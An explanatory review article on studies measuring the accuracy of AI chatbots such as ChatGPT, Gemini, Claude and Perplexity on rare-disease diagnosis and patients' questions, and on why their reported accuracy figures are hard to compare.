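# Accuracy of AI Chatbots on Rare Disease Questions, and the Difficulty of Comparing Them

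## Rare diseases, chatbots and how their accuracy is tested

A rare disease affects few people in a population, though countries disagree about how few. People with such diseases, their families and their doctors now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity about them, and since 2023 researchers have been testing how often the answers are right. Their results differ so much that an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

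### How rare is rare

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 141/2000* (2000), which offers incentives to companies that develop drugs for rare diseases, covers conditions that affect no more than 5 in 10,000 people. In the United States, a disease is rare under the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 if fewer than 200,000 people in the country have it, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That was 86 people per 100,000 at the time, according to *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019), compared with 50 per 100,000 under the European rule. *Global insight into rare disease and orphan drug definitions* (Abozaid, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) collected 209 definitions of rare diseases, ultra-rare diseases and the drugs for both from 93 articles, and found none that everyone accepts.

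A common cut-off for "ultra-rare" is 1 person in 50,000. The main meta-analysis of how well language models name rare diseases is *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies. This one calls a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in a million, a cut-off twenty times stricter, and the accuracy figures use that definition.

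Counts of rare diseases differ too, partly because some list subtypes of a disease separately. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues excluded subtypes and found 6,172 diseases in Orphanet, an expert-curated European database. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* (2026) gives nearly the same number, 6,147. *Enfermedades raras* (2025), a resolution of the World Health Assembly, the World Health Organization's governing body, puts the total above 7,000, and the FDA puts it above 10,000. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues estimated that 3.5% to 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people, has a rare disease at any one time. They consider this estimate conservative because it excludes rare cancers and infections, and because they had usable data for only about two-thirds of the remaining diseases.

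Of the 3,585 diseases in that analysis, 84.5% affect fewer than 1 person in a million, while 149 diseases account for roughly 80% of all patients. A researcher who picks test questions from a list of diseases will therefore get far more questions about very rare diseases than one who picks them from a clinic's records.

The same data help explain why reliable information is scarce. For 2,840 of the 3,585 diseases, Orphanet held no prevalence figure, only reports of individual cases or families. The diseases with individual case reports averaged about 34 cases each, which leaves doctors with very few cases to learn from and language models with very little text. The FDA points out that small numbers of patients also make clinical trials difficult. The World Health Assembly adds that specialists are few and far apart, and that more than 95% of rare diseases lack an effective treatment.

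Diagnosis can take years, but waits vary widely around the usual figure of "about five years". Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in 41 European countries and found a mean of 4.7 years from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis. The median was only about nine months; the mean was higher because a quarter of respondents waited more than five years. Before diagnosis, 22% saw at least eight health professionals and 73% had at least one misdiagnosis, which here includes having symptoms ignored or attributed to psychological causes. The survey excluded people still without a diagnosis. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* (2025) analysed 7,909 patients in southern Italy and found a shorter mean of 3.4 years, with 46% waiting more than one year.

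### What patients and parents use chatbots for

*Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (Blease, Jones and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 parents or guardians of a child with a rare disease and 41 adult patients between 1 November 2025 and 10 January 2026. Two US rare disease networks emailed the survey link to their members, so the 115 respondents were self-selected. Of these, 98 lived in the United States, three-quarters had a university degree, and 31 reported the same disease, tuberous sclerosis complex. The percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to rare disease families in general. The survey is more useful as a record of the kinds of things people do with these tools.

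Sixty-three of the 115 had used generative AI, which includes chatbots, for something related to the disease, 25 of them regularly. The most common purpose was looking for new treatments or clinical trials (53 people), followed by interpreting test results or clinical notes (37), finding specialists (29) and getting suggestions for a diagnosis (28). Fewer wanted emotional or social support (18) or help preparing questions for an appointment (17). Blease and colleagues also cite a large US survey from earlier in 2025, which gives a firmer estimate of how widespread this use is because it used a probability sample. In households with a rare disease, 38% reported using AI tools to learn about a condition or its treatment.

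Compared with traditional sources, 45 respondents rated AI-generated health information less trustworthy, 33 equally trustworthy and 7 more trustworthy, and 30 were unsure. Seventy-one were at least moderately concerned about its accuracy. Even so, 37 said that it had influenced their medical decisions, 10 of them strongly. Eleven said that it had contributed to a formal diagnosis (the paper's abstract gives 12). It is hard to judge whether that number is high or low, because only 22 respondents had been diagnosed since 2023, when chatbots were widely available.

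Some of the survey's main figures need careful reading because they include people who had never used generative AI. Ninety respondents had not discussed AI-generated information with a clinician, but 52 people in the survey had never used generative AI and may have had nothing to discuss. Twenty-three respondents reported such a discussion, so at least 40 of the 63 users did not report one. The 7 people who reported harm are 6% of the sample but would be 11% of the users.

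People can only report the harm they notice. One parent described a tool that misread a genetic report, mistaking a frameshift variant (extra or missing DNA letters that shift how the rest of the gene is read) for a nonsense variant (a change that creates a premature stop signal). Others reported made-up references and wrong information about a therapy. One patient complained of "information that is popular, but not accurate". Blease and colleagues point out that the parents who caught the genetic errors had unusual expertise, and that most users might have missed those errors.

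### Models, chatbots and web search

A language model is the trained system that produces the text, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. A chatbot is the product people use, such as ChatGPT, which combines a model with settings, instructions the user never sees and, often, web search. The company can replace the model without renaming the product. Researchers often send questions directly to a model through a programming interface, which bypasses the product's hidden instructions and sometimes its search. A result such as "ChatGPT scored 80%" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the model, the date and whether search was on.

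Without search, a chatbot's model answers from statistical patterns stored in its parameters during training. Those patterns include nothing later than the last training text, and they are weakest on topics that the text barely covered. With search, the software first sends a query to a search engine, then adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. This can supply a guideline from last month or a newly described disease (Blease and colleagues put the number of new rare diseases at about 250 a year). It can also lead to a different kind of error, since the search may return an outdated page or one about a disease with a similar name.

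Nguyen and colleagues found that models working alone put the correct disease first in 35.4% of cases, and systems with some form of added help, such as web search, did so in 52.5%. The 17-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of web search alone, because the second group also included systems that reason through a case in several steps and models with extra training on medical material, and the two groups did not all face the same cases. Four papers tested both kinds of system on the same cases, and in all four the added help improved the result, by 4.5 to 36 percentage points.

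### Two tasks

Some studies test whether a chatbot can answer a patient's question in prose, such as whether a sibling needs a genetic test or what a new drug does. The answers usually have no single correct wording, so a specialist reads and rates each one. Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *An Underexplored Frontier*, searched for studies of patient education and communication about rare diseases up to March 2026 and found 12. Nine used ready-made question sets, such as lists of frequently asked questions or questions selected by experts, and accuracy was the most common measure. ChatGPT appeared in all 12 studies, Gemini in three, Perplexity in two and Claude in one, so there is almost no evidence in this literature on whether Claude or Perplexity is better at answering patients' questions.

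Other studies test diagnosis. The chatbot or model receives a case description, either as ordinary clinical text or as a list of standardized terms for the patient's symptoms and signs, and has to name the disease, usually by giving a ranked list of possibilities. The researchers already know the diagnosis, so they can count how often it comes first (top-1 accuracy) or appears among the first five or ten (top-5 and top-10 accuracy). Nguyen and colleagues pooled 15 such studies, with 39,529 cases in total.

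A score on one task is weak evidence of performance on the other. A model may explain a named disease well and still fail to recognize it from the symptoms. Most people in the survey by Blease and colleagues already had a diagnosis, and their most common use of chatbots, looking for treatments and trials, is much closer to the prose task.

### The parts of an accuracy study

Every accuracy study has a set of questions, a system to test, the answers, raters or an answer key, a scoring rule and a summary number. An invented example shows how much each part affects the result. A parent asks, "My son has this condition. How often does he need a heart scan?" Suppose the specialists' guideline recommended a scan every three years until last year, when it changed to every year. The chatbot writes five sentences, of which four are correct and the fifth gives the interval as three years.

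- With a different question, the error might never surface. "What is this condition?" has an answer on hundreds of websites, and a question set full of such questions will produce high scores for almost any chatbot.
- A different system might get it right. A model whose training ended before the guideline changed can only give the old interval from memory, while the same model with web search may find the new one.
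- The answer itself can vary, because chatbots don't produce the same text every time. Over five attempts this one might give the correct interval three times. A study that asks once records either a success or a failure, depending on luck.
- A cardiologist who follows the new guideline will mark the answer wrong. A general pediatrician who remembers the old one may mark it right, and so will an answer key that nobody has updated.
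- Under a right-or-wrong rule the answer fails. On a scale from 1 to 5 it could easily get a 4, since most of it is correct and only one detail is off. Whether that detail is minor depends on what a missed scan would mean for the child.

Researchers then summarize the ratings in one number, which can vary widely depending on how they calculate it. Suppose a study has 20 questions, and the raters give nine answers a 5, seven a 4, three a 3 and one a 2. The mean is 4.2 out of 5, which a researcher could report as 84%. Counting every answer rated 4 or higher as accurate gives 80%, and counting only those rated 5 gives 45%.

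Grading diagnoses takes less judgment than grading written explanations, because the correct answer is the name of a disease. But if the correct disease is third on the chatbot's list, the case counts as a failure under top-1 accuracy and a success under top-5. Researchers must also decide whether to accept a broader name, such as the disease family instead of the exact subtype.

Published accuracies for diagnosis vary widely. On RareBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of cases with known answers and a scoring rule), Nguyen and colleagues report top-1 accuracies from 14.6% for Gemini Pro, an early Google model working alone, to 65.8% for DeepRare, a system that works through each case in several steps. DeepRare scored 73% on one set of cases and 29% on another. MINT, a model with extra training on rare disease cases, scored 47.6% on diseases included in its training and 7.0% on diseases that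 were not. The pooled figure is 43.3%, and 11 of the 19 results behind it come from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Across both diagnosis and patients' questions, published accuracies range from below 20% to above 95%.

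## Expert ratings of answers to patients' questions

Across the 12 studies that Zhan and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's accuracy on patients' questions ranged from about 70% to 100%, and other chatbots did about as well. The models tested below date from 2025 or earlier, and most are several generations old, so their scores don't measure how accurate current chatbots are. Their mistakes are more useful because they show which questions are hard to answer well.

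### Four chatbots and 102 questions in Korean

Only one study in that review included Claude. In *Evaluating the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Support Genetic Counseling*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the most advanced versions of four chatbots then available, between 22 September and 4 October 2024: ChatGPT with o1-preview, Gemini Advanced, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Perplexity's Sonar Huge with web search on.

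The questions, all in Korean, covered four diseases. Huntington's disease (29 questions) is an inherited brain disease that usually starts in adulthood, and spinal muscular atrophy (26) is an inherited loss of the nerve cells that control muscles. Down syndrome (25) results from extra material from chromosome 21. ROHHAD syndrome (22) is an extremely rare childhood disorder that causes sudden weight gain, breathing problems and faulty control of hormones and automatic body functions. Jeon and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and sorted them into general information, diagnosis, treatment, prognosis and counseling. The counseling questions covered topics such as the risk for a second child, genetic tests for children, patient groups and public support.

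Two professors and two postgraduate students in genetic counseling scored the answers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which chatbot had written them. Each rater gave an answer a single score covering its professionalism, accuracy and likely effect on patients and families, so the published scores don't show whether an answer lost points for a wrong fact, a clumsy explanation or an alarming tone. With four raters and 102 questions, each chatbot received 408 scores.

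| Chatbot | Mean score | Scores of 4 or 5 | Scores of 1 or 2 | Answers averaging below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o1-preview | 4.24 | 85.5% | 1.5% | 2 |
| Gemini Advanced | 4.15 | 82.8% | 2.0% | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.13 | 78.2% | 1.5% | 2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Huge | 3.35 | 36.0% | 7.6% | 9 |

The top three chatbots' scores were too close to separate statistically, and Perplexity's were clearly lower. Its mean was low mostly because many of its answers were mediocre. Of its 408 scores, 230 were 3s, and a few of its answers were badly wrong.

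Jeon and colleagues also compared the chatbots on each type of question for each disease and found significant differences in nine of the 20 comparisons. Only in counseling did the chatbots differ for all four diseases, and Perplexity did worst there. The other five differences were in diagnosis for Huntington's disease, diagnosis and treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, general information for Down syndrome, and prognosis for ROHHAD.

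Jeon and colleagues had expected Perplexity to do better than the others because it cites its sources. They attributed its poor result to factual errors, missing details and citations of unreliable pages. The study can't show whether web search makes answers worse, because it compared four whole products and never ran the same model with search on and off. The language may also have mattered, but the study did not repeat the questions in English. Jeon and colleagues point out that Korean accounts for 0.8% of digital content and English for 52.1%, so a chatbot searching in Korean has far fewer pages to find.

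Averaged over the four chatbots, the scores by disease were 4.04 for spinal muscular atrophy, 4.01 for Huntington's disease, 3.92 for Down syndrome and 3.87 for ROHHAD. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.105), which Jeon and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that chatbots do worse where information is scarce. Four diseases are a small sample for that conclusion, and the only truly obscure one, ROHHAD, had the lowest mean. Each disease also had its own set of questions, so differences in question difficulty could hide an effect of rarity or be mistaken for one.

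The published scores include revisions the raters made in a second round. After scoring independently, they reviewed items on which they differed by two points or more, items that averaged below 3, and items that some had marked poor and others satisfactory. They explained their reasons and could change their scores, which they did for 30 of the 38 items they re-examined. This is a sensible way to catch errors, because a rater who spots a wrong number can point it out to the three who missed it. But the second round concentrated on low and disputed scores, so if all four raters had overlooked an error in a fluent answer and given it a 4 or 5, they would have had no reason to review it.

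### The worst answers

Fifteen of the 408 answers averaged below 3. Jeon and colleagues classed nine of these as inaccurate and six as missing critical information.

Claude made the most serious mistake, on a question about Down syndrome. A parent reports that a first child's chromosome test reads "46,XX,i(21)(q10)" and asks what this means and how likely Down syndrome is in the next pregnancy. The code describes a chromosome made of two joined long arms of chromosome 21. A healthy parent can carry this chromosome in place of the usual two separate copies. Such a parent passes on either the joined chromosome, which gives the baby three copies of the long arm, or no chromosome 21, which an embryo does not survive, so nearly every baby born to a carrier has Down syndrome. Claude put the chance at 1%, while Jeon and colleagues put it close to 100%. All four raters scored the answer 1.

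The question is harder than it may appear, because it gives the child's test result but not the parents'. If neither parent carries the joined chromosome, it arose by chance in the child, and the risk for the next pregnancy is about 1% or less. The best answer is that both parents need a chromosome test before anyone can tell them their risk. A flat 1% is dangerous mainly because it could persuade a carrier to skip that test. The raters seem to have found the question difficult too. Their scores for Perplexity's answer had a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so at least one rater must have given it a 5 and at least one a 2 or lower.

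Perplexity's answer about treating spinal muscular atrophy before birth averaged 1.75, while the other three chatbots each averaged 4.50 on the same question. Perplexity wrongly described prenatal treatment as available in South Korea. An error like this could lead expectant parents to look for a treatment that no hospital in the country offers.

Perplexity also described ROHHAD as a genetic disorder, citing personal blogs and other sources of low credibility. Jeon and colleagues count this as an error. Two of the questions depended on whether the syndrome is genetic: how likely a second child is to have it, and whether a patient's own children could inherit it. Perplexity scored 1.00 on both, while the other three chatbots scored between 3.50 and 4.75. The error came from Perplexity's choice of sources, and its citations would not have protected readers who didn't check what kind of pages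 they led to.

Some answers to seemingly easy questions received low scores. ChatGPT's two answers below 3 both addressed whether a disease is rare, one for Down syndrome and one for ROHHAD. The differing definitions of rarity may explain the low score for Down syndrome, but they can't easily explain the one for ROHHAD, which is rare by any definition. The raters may have marked that answer down for an omission. Gemini's two low-scoring answers were both about Huntington's disease, one on the tests that confirm it and one on progress towards new treatments.

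The chatbots rarely did badly on the same question. The 15 low-scoring answers came from 14 questions, and two chatbots scored low on only one of them, whether ROHHAD is rare. A family that asked a second chatbot would usually have got a better answer, but would still have had to decide which answer to believe.

### Kidney disease, amyloidosis and the retina

van Eerde, Teixeira and colleagues (2025), in *Risks and benefits of ChatGPT in informing patients and families*, had specialists question ChatGPT themselves. They recruited participants at the 2024 meeting of ERKNet, a European network for rare kidney diseases. Each participant chose a disease from their own field, pasted a fixed series of questions in English into ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and scored the replies from 1 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive). The analysis covers 42 experts and 12 patient representatives, who chose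 28 diseases between them. Four more experts took part, but van Eerde and colleagues excluded them because they had typed imprecise names such as "polycystic kidney disease", which covers more than one condition.

The experts gave ChatGPT a median score of 4 for the scientific correctness of its explanations of the disease, its answers about how ill the patient would become, and its dietary advice. The median was 4.5 for advice on genetic testing and 3 for answers about alternative treatments, the lowest for any of the standard questions. Both the experts and the patient representatives rated helpfulness, and the median was 3 for answers about alternative treatments, finding a nearby doctor for a second opinion, and recommending other reliable sources.

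The participants' comments explain some of these scores. One complained that ChatGPT "recommends ginger and licorice!" as alternative treatments. Licorice can raise blood pressure and lower potassium, which makes it poor advice for many people with kidney disease. Several participants found the suggested organizations too American. ChatGPT named the Mayo Clinic and the US National Kidney Foundation but left out ERKNet. The participants were at an ERKNet meeting, so they may have been especially likely to notice this.

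One expert called an answer about nephrogenic diabetes insipidus "potentially harmful". In this disease the kidneys cannot concentrate urine, so patients lose water quickly. ChatGPT advised seeking medical help at signs of dehydration such as a dry mouth or sunken eyes, but the expert objected that these patients should seek help earlier. Even so, van Eerde and colleagues report that they found no answer that was entirely incorrect or immediately dangerous. The two judgments are compatible if the advice was reasonable for most people but would lead someone with this disease to seek help too late.

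This study is better evidence of specialists' impressions than of ChatGPT's error rate. Each answer was scored by one person, who had chosen the disease and knew that the answer came from ChatGPT. The results also combine versions 3.5 and 4.0. Both the experts and the patient representatives gave a median rating of 3 when asked how safe ChatGPT might be for patients and families.

*A Multidisciplinary Assessment of ChatGPT’s Knowledge of Amyloidosis* (King, Samaan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring an error rate. In amyloidosis, misfolded proteins build up in organs such as the heart, gut and nerves. King and colleagues took 98 questions from the websites of medical societies and institutions and from Facebook support groups, and tested versions of ChatGPT from February and March 2023, neither of which had internet access. Specialists graded each answer as comprehensive, correct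 but inadequate, partly incorrect or completely incorrect.

Of GPT-4's 98 answers, 82 were comprehensive, 11 were correct but inadequate and 5 contained an error. Only 83 of GPT-3.5's answers were graded, because the neurologist had time to grade only GPT-4's answers to the 15 neurology questions. On the 83 questions graded for both models, GPT-3.5 made errors in 9 answers and GPT-4 in 3.

GPT-4 made errors on 5% of the questions overall, all of them about the gut or the nerves. It made none in 56 general questions about amyloidosis or in 12 about the heart, but 3 in 15 about the gut and 2 in 15 about the nerves, for an error rate of 12% across the 42 specialist questions. GPT-3.5 also made 3 errors on the gut questions. One of them, which recommended probiotics and digestive enzymes as treatment for amyloidosis of the gut, was the only answer in the study that a grader marked completely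 incorrect. Some of the difference between specialties may come from the graders, because only one physician graded each specialty's questions and the gastroenterologist may have been stricter than the cardiologist.

Chatbots' answers to patients' questions scored highest for retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that slowly destroys the retina. In *Evaluation of the artificial intelligence chatbots in frequently asked questions*, Biçer and Şahlı (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 30 questions about the disease, taken from websites found through a Google search. Biçer and Şahlı, both ophthalmologists, scored the answers from 1 to 5 and settled their differences by discussion. The mean score was 4.97 for ChatGPT and 4.87 for Gemini.

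These figures correspond to 29 perfect scores out of 30 for ChatGPT and 28 for Gemini, so the two are hard to tell apart. Gemini's remaining answers scored 4 and 2. The answer that scored 2 would interest a patient most, but Biçer and Şahlı don't discuss what was wrong with it. It is also unclear which version of Gemini they tested. The title names version 2.0, but the results tables name version 1.5. The abstract gives the test date as March 2025, but the methods section gives it as 31 March 2024, before Gemini 2.0 existed.

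A second team also tested questions about retinitis pigmentosa and rated the answers less favorably. *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions* (Cohen, Tailor and colleagues, 2026) covered ten uncommon retinal conditions, with five questions on each taken from the frequently asked questions that Google displays. In January 2025 the team put these questions to ChatGPT with the o1 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Microsoft Copilot. Three retina specialists scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Mean accuracy across all 50 questions was 4.02 for ChatGPT, 4.16 for Gemini and 3.81 for Copilot.

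On the five questions about retinitis pigmentosa, ChatGPT scored 4.40 and Gemini 4.27. Both scores are more than half a point below those reported by Biçer and Şahlı, although ChatGPT was using a newer model. The two sets of questions were not identical, but both were basic. Stricter raters and a different scale are more plausible explanations for the lower scores than a decline in the chatbots.

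Answers about retinoschisis, a splitting of the retina's layers, scored lowest in Cohen and colleagues' study, with a mean of 3.53 across the three chatbots. The name covers both an inherited disease of boys and a mostly harmless change that comes with age. A question such as "What is the prognosis for retinoschisis?" has a different answer for each, which may partly explain the low scores. Answers about retinopathy of prematurity, a well-known complication of early birth, scored 3.87, lower than those for several of the inherited diseases. These scores show no simple link between how much doctors know about a disease and how well a chatbot answers questions about it.

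Specialists do not always rate chatbots' answers highly. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, asked seven models 25 questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases in which lymphatic vessels develop abnormally. Three physicians who specialize in these diseases scored the answers for accuracy alone, without knowing which model had produced them. GPT-4 averaged 4.77. The other six, small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that a hospital can run on its own computers, averaged between 2.64 and 3.53. The same physicians rated every model on the same questions, so the gap of more than a point between GPT-4 and the best small model is good evidence of a real difference. The result also matters to people who use a medical chatbot on a hospital or charity website, because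 the product's name may not indicate the model's size.

### How doctors' own answers score

A score of 4.2 out of 5 is hard to judge without knowing what score a specialist's answers would get. Weber, Noll and colleagues (2025) offer the most direct comparison in *MedBot vs RealDoc*. They took 103 real questions and physicians' replies from EXABO, an online service for questions about rare lung diseases, and generated answers to the same questions with GPT-4 and BioMistral 7B, a small open medical model. Four other physicians scored all the answers between June and July 2024. The raters did not know that any of the text came from AI, and the survey software kept them from comparing answers to the same question side by side.

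| Mean score out of 5 | GPT-4 | Physicians | BioMistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.24 | 3.70 | 3.25 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.38 | 4.02 | 3.64 |
| Relevance | 4.22 | 3.72 | 3.38 |
| Empathy | 3.57 | 2.98 | 2.84 |

GPT-4 scored higher than the physicians on all four measures, including correctness. This is striking for a model that is now old, but the conditions favored GPT-4 in several ways.

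- Weber and colleagues gave GPT-4 documents about the six diseases from Orphanet, including contact details for specialists. Many EXABO users want a recommendation for a doctor or a treatment center. This is the kind of question on which ordinary ChatGPT did poorly in the kidney study, so the documents probably helped a good deal.
- GPT-4's answers were often longer than the physicians'. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that length can influence ratings.
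- The physicians wrote for a free online service, probably in a hurry. A reply of three sentences may have been all that they had time for, and it doesn't measure what they know or what they would tell a patient in a consultation.
- The questions and replies date from March 2019 to February 2024, and the raters scored correctness against "current medical standards". A reply that was right in 2019 could have lost points in 2024.

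Raters still scored a few of GPT-4's answers as incorrect or absolutely incorrect. A fair conclusion is that GPT-4, with good reference material, wrote better replies than busy specialists did on a web forum. This comparison is relevant to patients whose alternative is such a forum or no specialist at all.

Experts' answers to patients' questions were already uneven in quality before AI chatbots were available. *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis* (d'Alquen, De Boeck and colleagues, 2012) examined a European website where patients and their families could ask cystic fibrosis experts questions in their own language. Four raters scored the content of 108 answers written between 2007 and 2009, using the versions from before a European coordinator corrected them. Each answer could earn up to 6 points for correctness, 2 for completeness and 2 for openness,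 which meant leaving room for other reasonable approaches. A total of 8 or more counted as good, and 4 to 7 as satisfactory.

The average answer was good in the Dutch, English, German and Czech sections of the site, though only just in the last two, and satisfactory in the Romanian and Lithuanian ones. The Dutch answers scored highest, with means above 9 out of 10. Unlike in the other sections, junior doctors drafted each answer, a group discussed what was wrong or missing, and a moderator approved the result. These scores can't be compared directly with those of the chatbots, because the scale, the disease and the decade are all different. They do suggest that the standard meant by "as good as an expert" varies, and that it is higher when colleagues check the expert's draft than when the expert works alone.

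### Which questions go wrong

Chatbots do best on questions that have the same answer for everyone, which usually include "What is this disease?" and "Is it inherited?" GPT-4 made no errors on 56 general questions about amyloidosis, a typical result for this kind of question. Errors are concentrated in questions where the right answer depends on the person, the place or the date, or where doctors have no settled answer.

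The risk to a future child depends on the person, and may depend on a parent's test result that the question leaves out. A chatbot that immediately gives a number skips the most important step, which is finding out these details. Perplexity averaged 2.00 when Jeon and colleagues asked about the chance of Down syndrome in a second child, a more ordinary question than the one Claude answered poorly. Answers about when to seek help also depend on the patient's circumstances, since the safe threshold varies with the disease.

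The right answer to a question about available treatments, second opinions or financial support can depend on where the patient lives. Perplexity scored 2.50 when asked about the support that Korea offers to families affected by ROHHAD, and ChatGPT referred Europeans with kidney disease to American organizations. van Eerde and colleagues suggest telling the chatbot which city or country the patient lives in. They base this advice on their experience and did not test whether it improves the answers.

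Answers to treatment questions also go out of date. Gemini's answer on new treatments for Huntington's disease averaged 2.50. Cohen and colleagues had the chatbots write short educational texts as well as answer questions. A separate panel of retina specialists most often criticized these texts for omitting gene therapy, not explaining technical terms, and lacking information on prognosis and long-term monitoring. The texts still scored between 4.30 and 4.85 for accuracy, so an accurate text about an inherited eye disease can omit a development that is important to families.

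It is hard to say what a correct answer is when no guideline exists. d'Alquen and colleagues examined 11 expert answers that had received both "good" and "poor" grades, either from different raters or from the same rater a year apart. Eight of them were on topics with no guideline or standard. Alternative treatments often lack guidelines, and so do whole diseases.

Hard flaccid syndrome is one such disease, a poorly understood condition in which the penis stays semirigid when not erect, often with pain and erectile problems. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome* (Abdessater, Sawaya and colleagues, 2026), three urologists graded the answers ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) gave to 16 questions about it, using nearly the same four grades as the amyloidosis study, and a fourth settled disagreements. The team asked each question twice, on 27 November and 1 December 2025. In the first round, 7 answers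 were correct and comprehensive, 8 were correct but inadequate, and 1 mixed correct and incorrect information. In the second, the counts were 10, 6 and 0.

The weakest answers were to questions about symptoms, such as whether they are dangerous or have long-term effects. None of these four answers was rated comprehensive in the first round, and only one was in the second. Abdessater and colleagues report that 14 of the 16 answers kept the same grade. But by their own counts, the number of comprehensive answers rose by three, so at least three grades must have changed. With so few questions, the percentages mean little, but general descriptions did better than specialist detail, as in the amyloidosis study.

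In both studies, more answers left something out than contained an error (11 against 5 for GPT-4 on amyloidosis, and 8 against 1 in the first round on hard flaccid syndrome). The amyloidosis omissions included symptoms of damage to the autonomic nerves, which control functions such as blood pressure and digestion. A patient may catch a false statement by checking it against another source, but an omission leaves nothing to check. For example, someone with amyloidosis who reads about numb feet but not about fainting on standing up has no reason to connect the fainting with the disease.

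The test questions may also be easier for chatbots than real ones. Zhan and colleagues found that only two of the 12 studies in their review used real patients' questions from existing collections, and only three drew explicitly on patient organizations or online health platforms to develop their questions. Most sets reflected what clinicians think patients ask. Real questions on EXABO often included a history and a request for a named specialist, while ten of Cohen and colleagues' 50 questions had the form "What is retinoblastoma?" Zhan and colleagues also found only two studies that included patient advocates or community representatives among the raters. Specialists are the right people to judge whether a statement about gene therapy is true, but they are less able to notice when an answer misses what a parent is worried about.

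### Newer models

Specialists' ratings of chatbots' prose answers lag well behind the release of new models. The newest chatbots with such ratings appear to be ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.0 Sonnet. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* reports ratings of their answers to 80 questions. No comparable ratings seem to exist yet for models released in 2026.

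Examination questions give some indication of how newer models have improved. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* (Basdemirci and Tassoker, 2026) tested three models released in late 2025 on 233 multiple-choice questions from Turkey's national examination for medical specialists. GPT-5.1 answered 97.9% correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 96.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.1%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The examination papers are public, so some of the questions might have been in the models' training data. Basdemirci therefore wrote 40 new questions. The models got 40, 39 and 38 of these right, so memorization is unlikely to explain the high scores.

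All three models got the same four questions wrong. One required calculating a protein's length from a stretch of DNA, and another was about the diagnostic criteria for celiac disease. The examinations go back to 2011, so outdated official answers may explain some of these errors, though Basdemirci and Tassoker did not check for this.

These scores suggest that the newest of these models rarely lack the textbook genetics needed to answer a patient's question. They are weaker evidence about the failures described above. A multiple-choice question contains all the facts needed to answer it and lists the correct answer among the options, whereas a parent's question may leave out the decisive test result, which the chatbot then has to ask for. Basdemirci and Tassoker told each model to justify its choice briefly but scored only the choice, so the quality of the explanations, the part closest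 to what a patient would read, remains unknown.

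## What the rating scales measure

In studies of chatbots' answers, "accuracy" refers to at least five qualities. An answer is factually correct if its statements are true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the patient needs. It is safe if following it would not harm the patient or delay care. It is well sourced if it cites good sources for its claims, and readable if patients can understand it. An answer can have some of these qualities and lack others. For example, a list of approved drugs may be correct and well sourced but omit a side effect that should send a patient to hospital.

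Ratings of the same answers can differ widely depending on the quality being graded. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (2026), a language model graded 6,291 answers from rheumatology chatbots on several qualities. It gave the top rating for safety to 95.3% of the answers, for correctness to 79.1%, for completeness to 63.7%, and for readiness to give to patients to 21.9%. Its grades for how closely the answers followed guidelines agreed only weakly with physicians' grades, which is a reason for caution about its other grades too.

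Many studies combine several of these qualities in one score. The raters in Jeon and colleagues' Korean study did so, and the "accuracy" scale in *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education* (2026) measures both correctness and completeness. On such a scale, a score of 3 could mean that an answer was correct but incomplete, or thorough but contained an error. The amyloidosis study avoided this problem by giving correct but inadequate answers a separate grade.

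### The main instruments

| Instrument | Scale | What raters score |
|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | Usually 1 to 5 | Whatever the researchers choose |
| DISCERN | 16 items, 16 to 80 points | Reliability and coverage of information about treatments |
| Global Quality Score (GQS) | 1 to 5 | Overall quality, flow and usefulness to patients |
| EQIP | 20 yes-or-no items, 0 to 100 | Completeness, presentation and usability |
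| JAMA benchmarks | 0 to 4 | Whether the author, sources, funding or interests, and date are given |
| PEMAT-P | Two percentages | How easy a text is to understand, and to act on |
| Web Resource Rating (WRR) | 13 items, converted to a percentage | Use of research evidence, openness about sources, ease of use |
| Readability formulas | Usually a US school grade | Length of words and sentences |

Only the Likert scale can measure factual correctness directly, and only if the researchers define it that way. The others were mostly designed for leaflets and web pages.

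DISCERN is the scale that readers are most likely to mistake for a measure of accuracy. *The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) describes it as a tool for judging written information about treatment choices. Raters score each of the 16 items from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). The first eight items, listed in the University of Oxford's *The DISCERN Questionnaire*, cover reliability, including whether the text gives its sources (item 4), their dates (item 5) and places to find further support (item 7). Items 9 to 15 cover treatments, including how they work, their benefits and risks, and what happens without treatment. Item 16 is an overall rating. Because the lowest possible total is 16, a score of 40 out of 80 is only 38% of the way up the scale.

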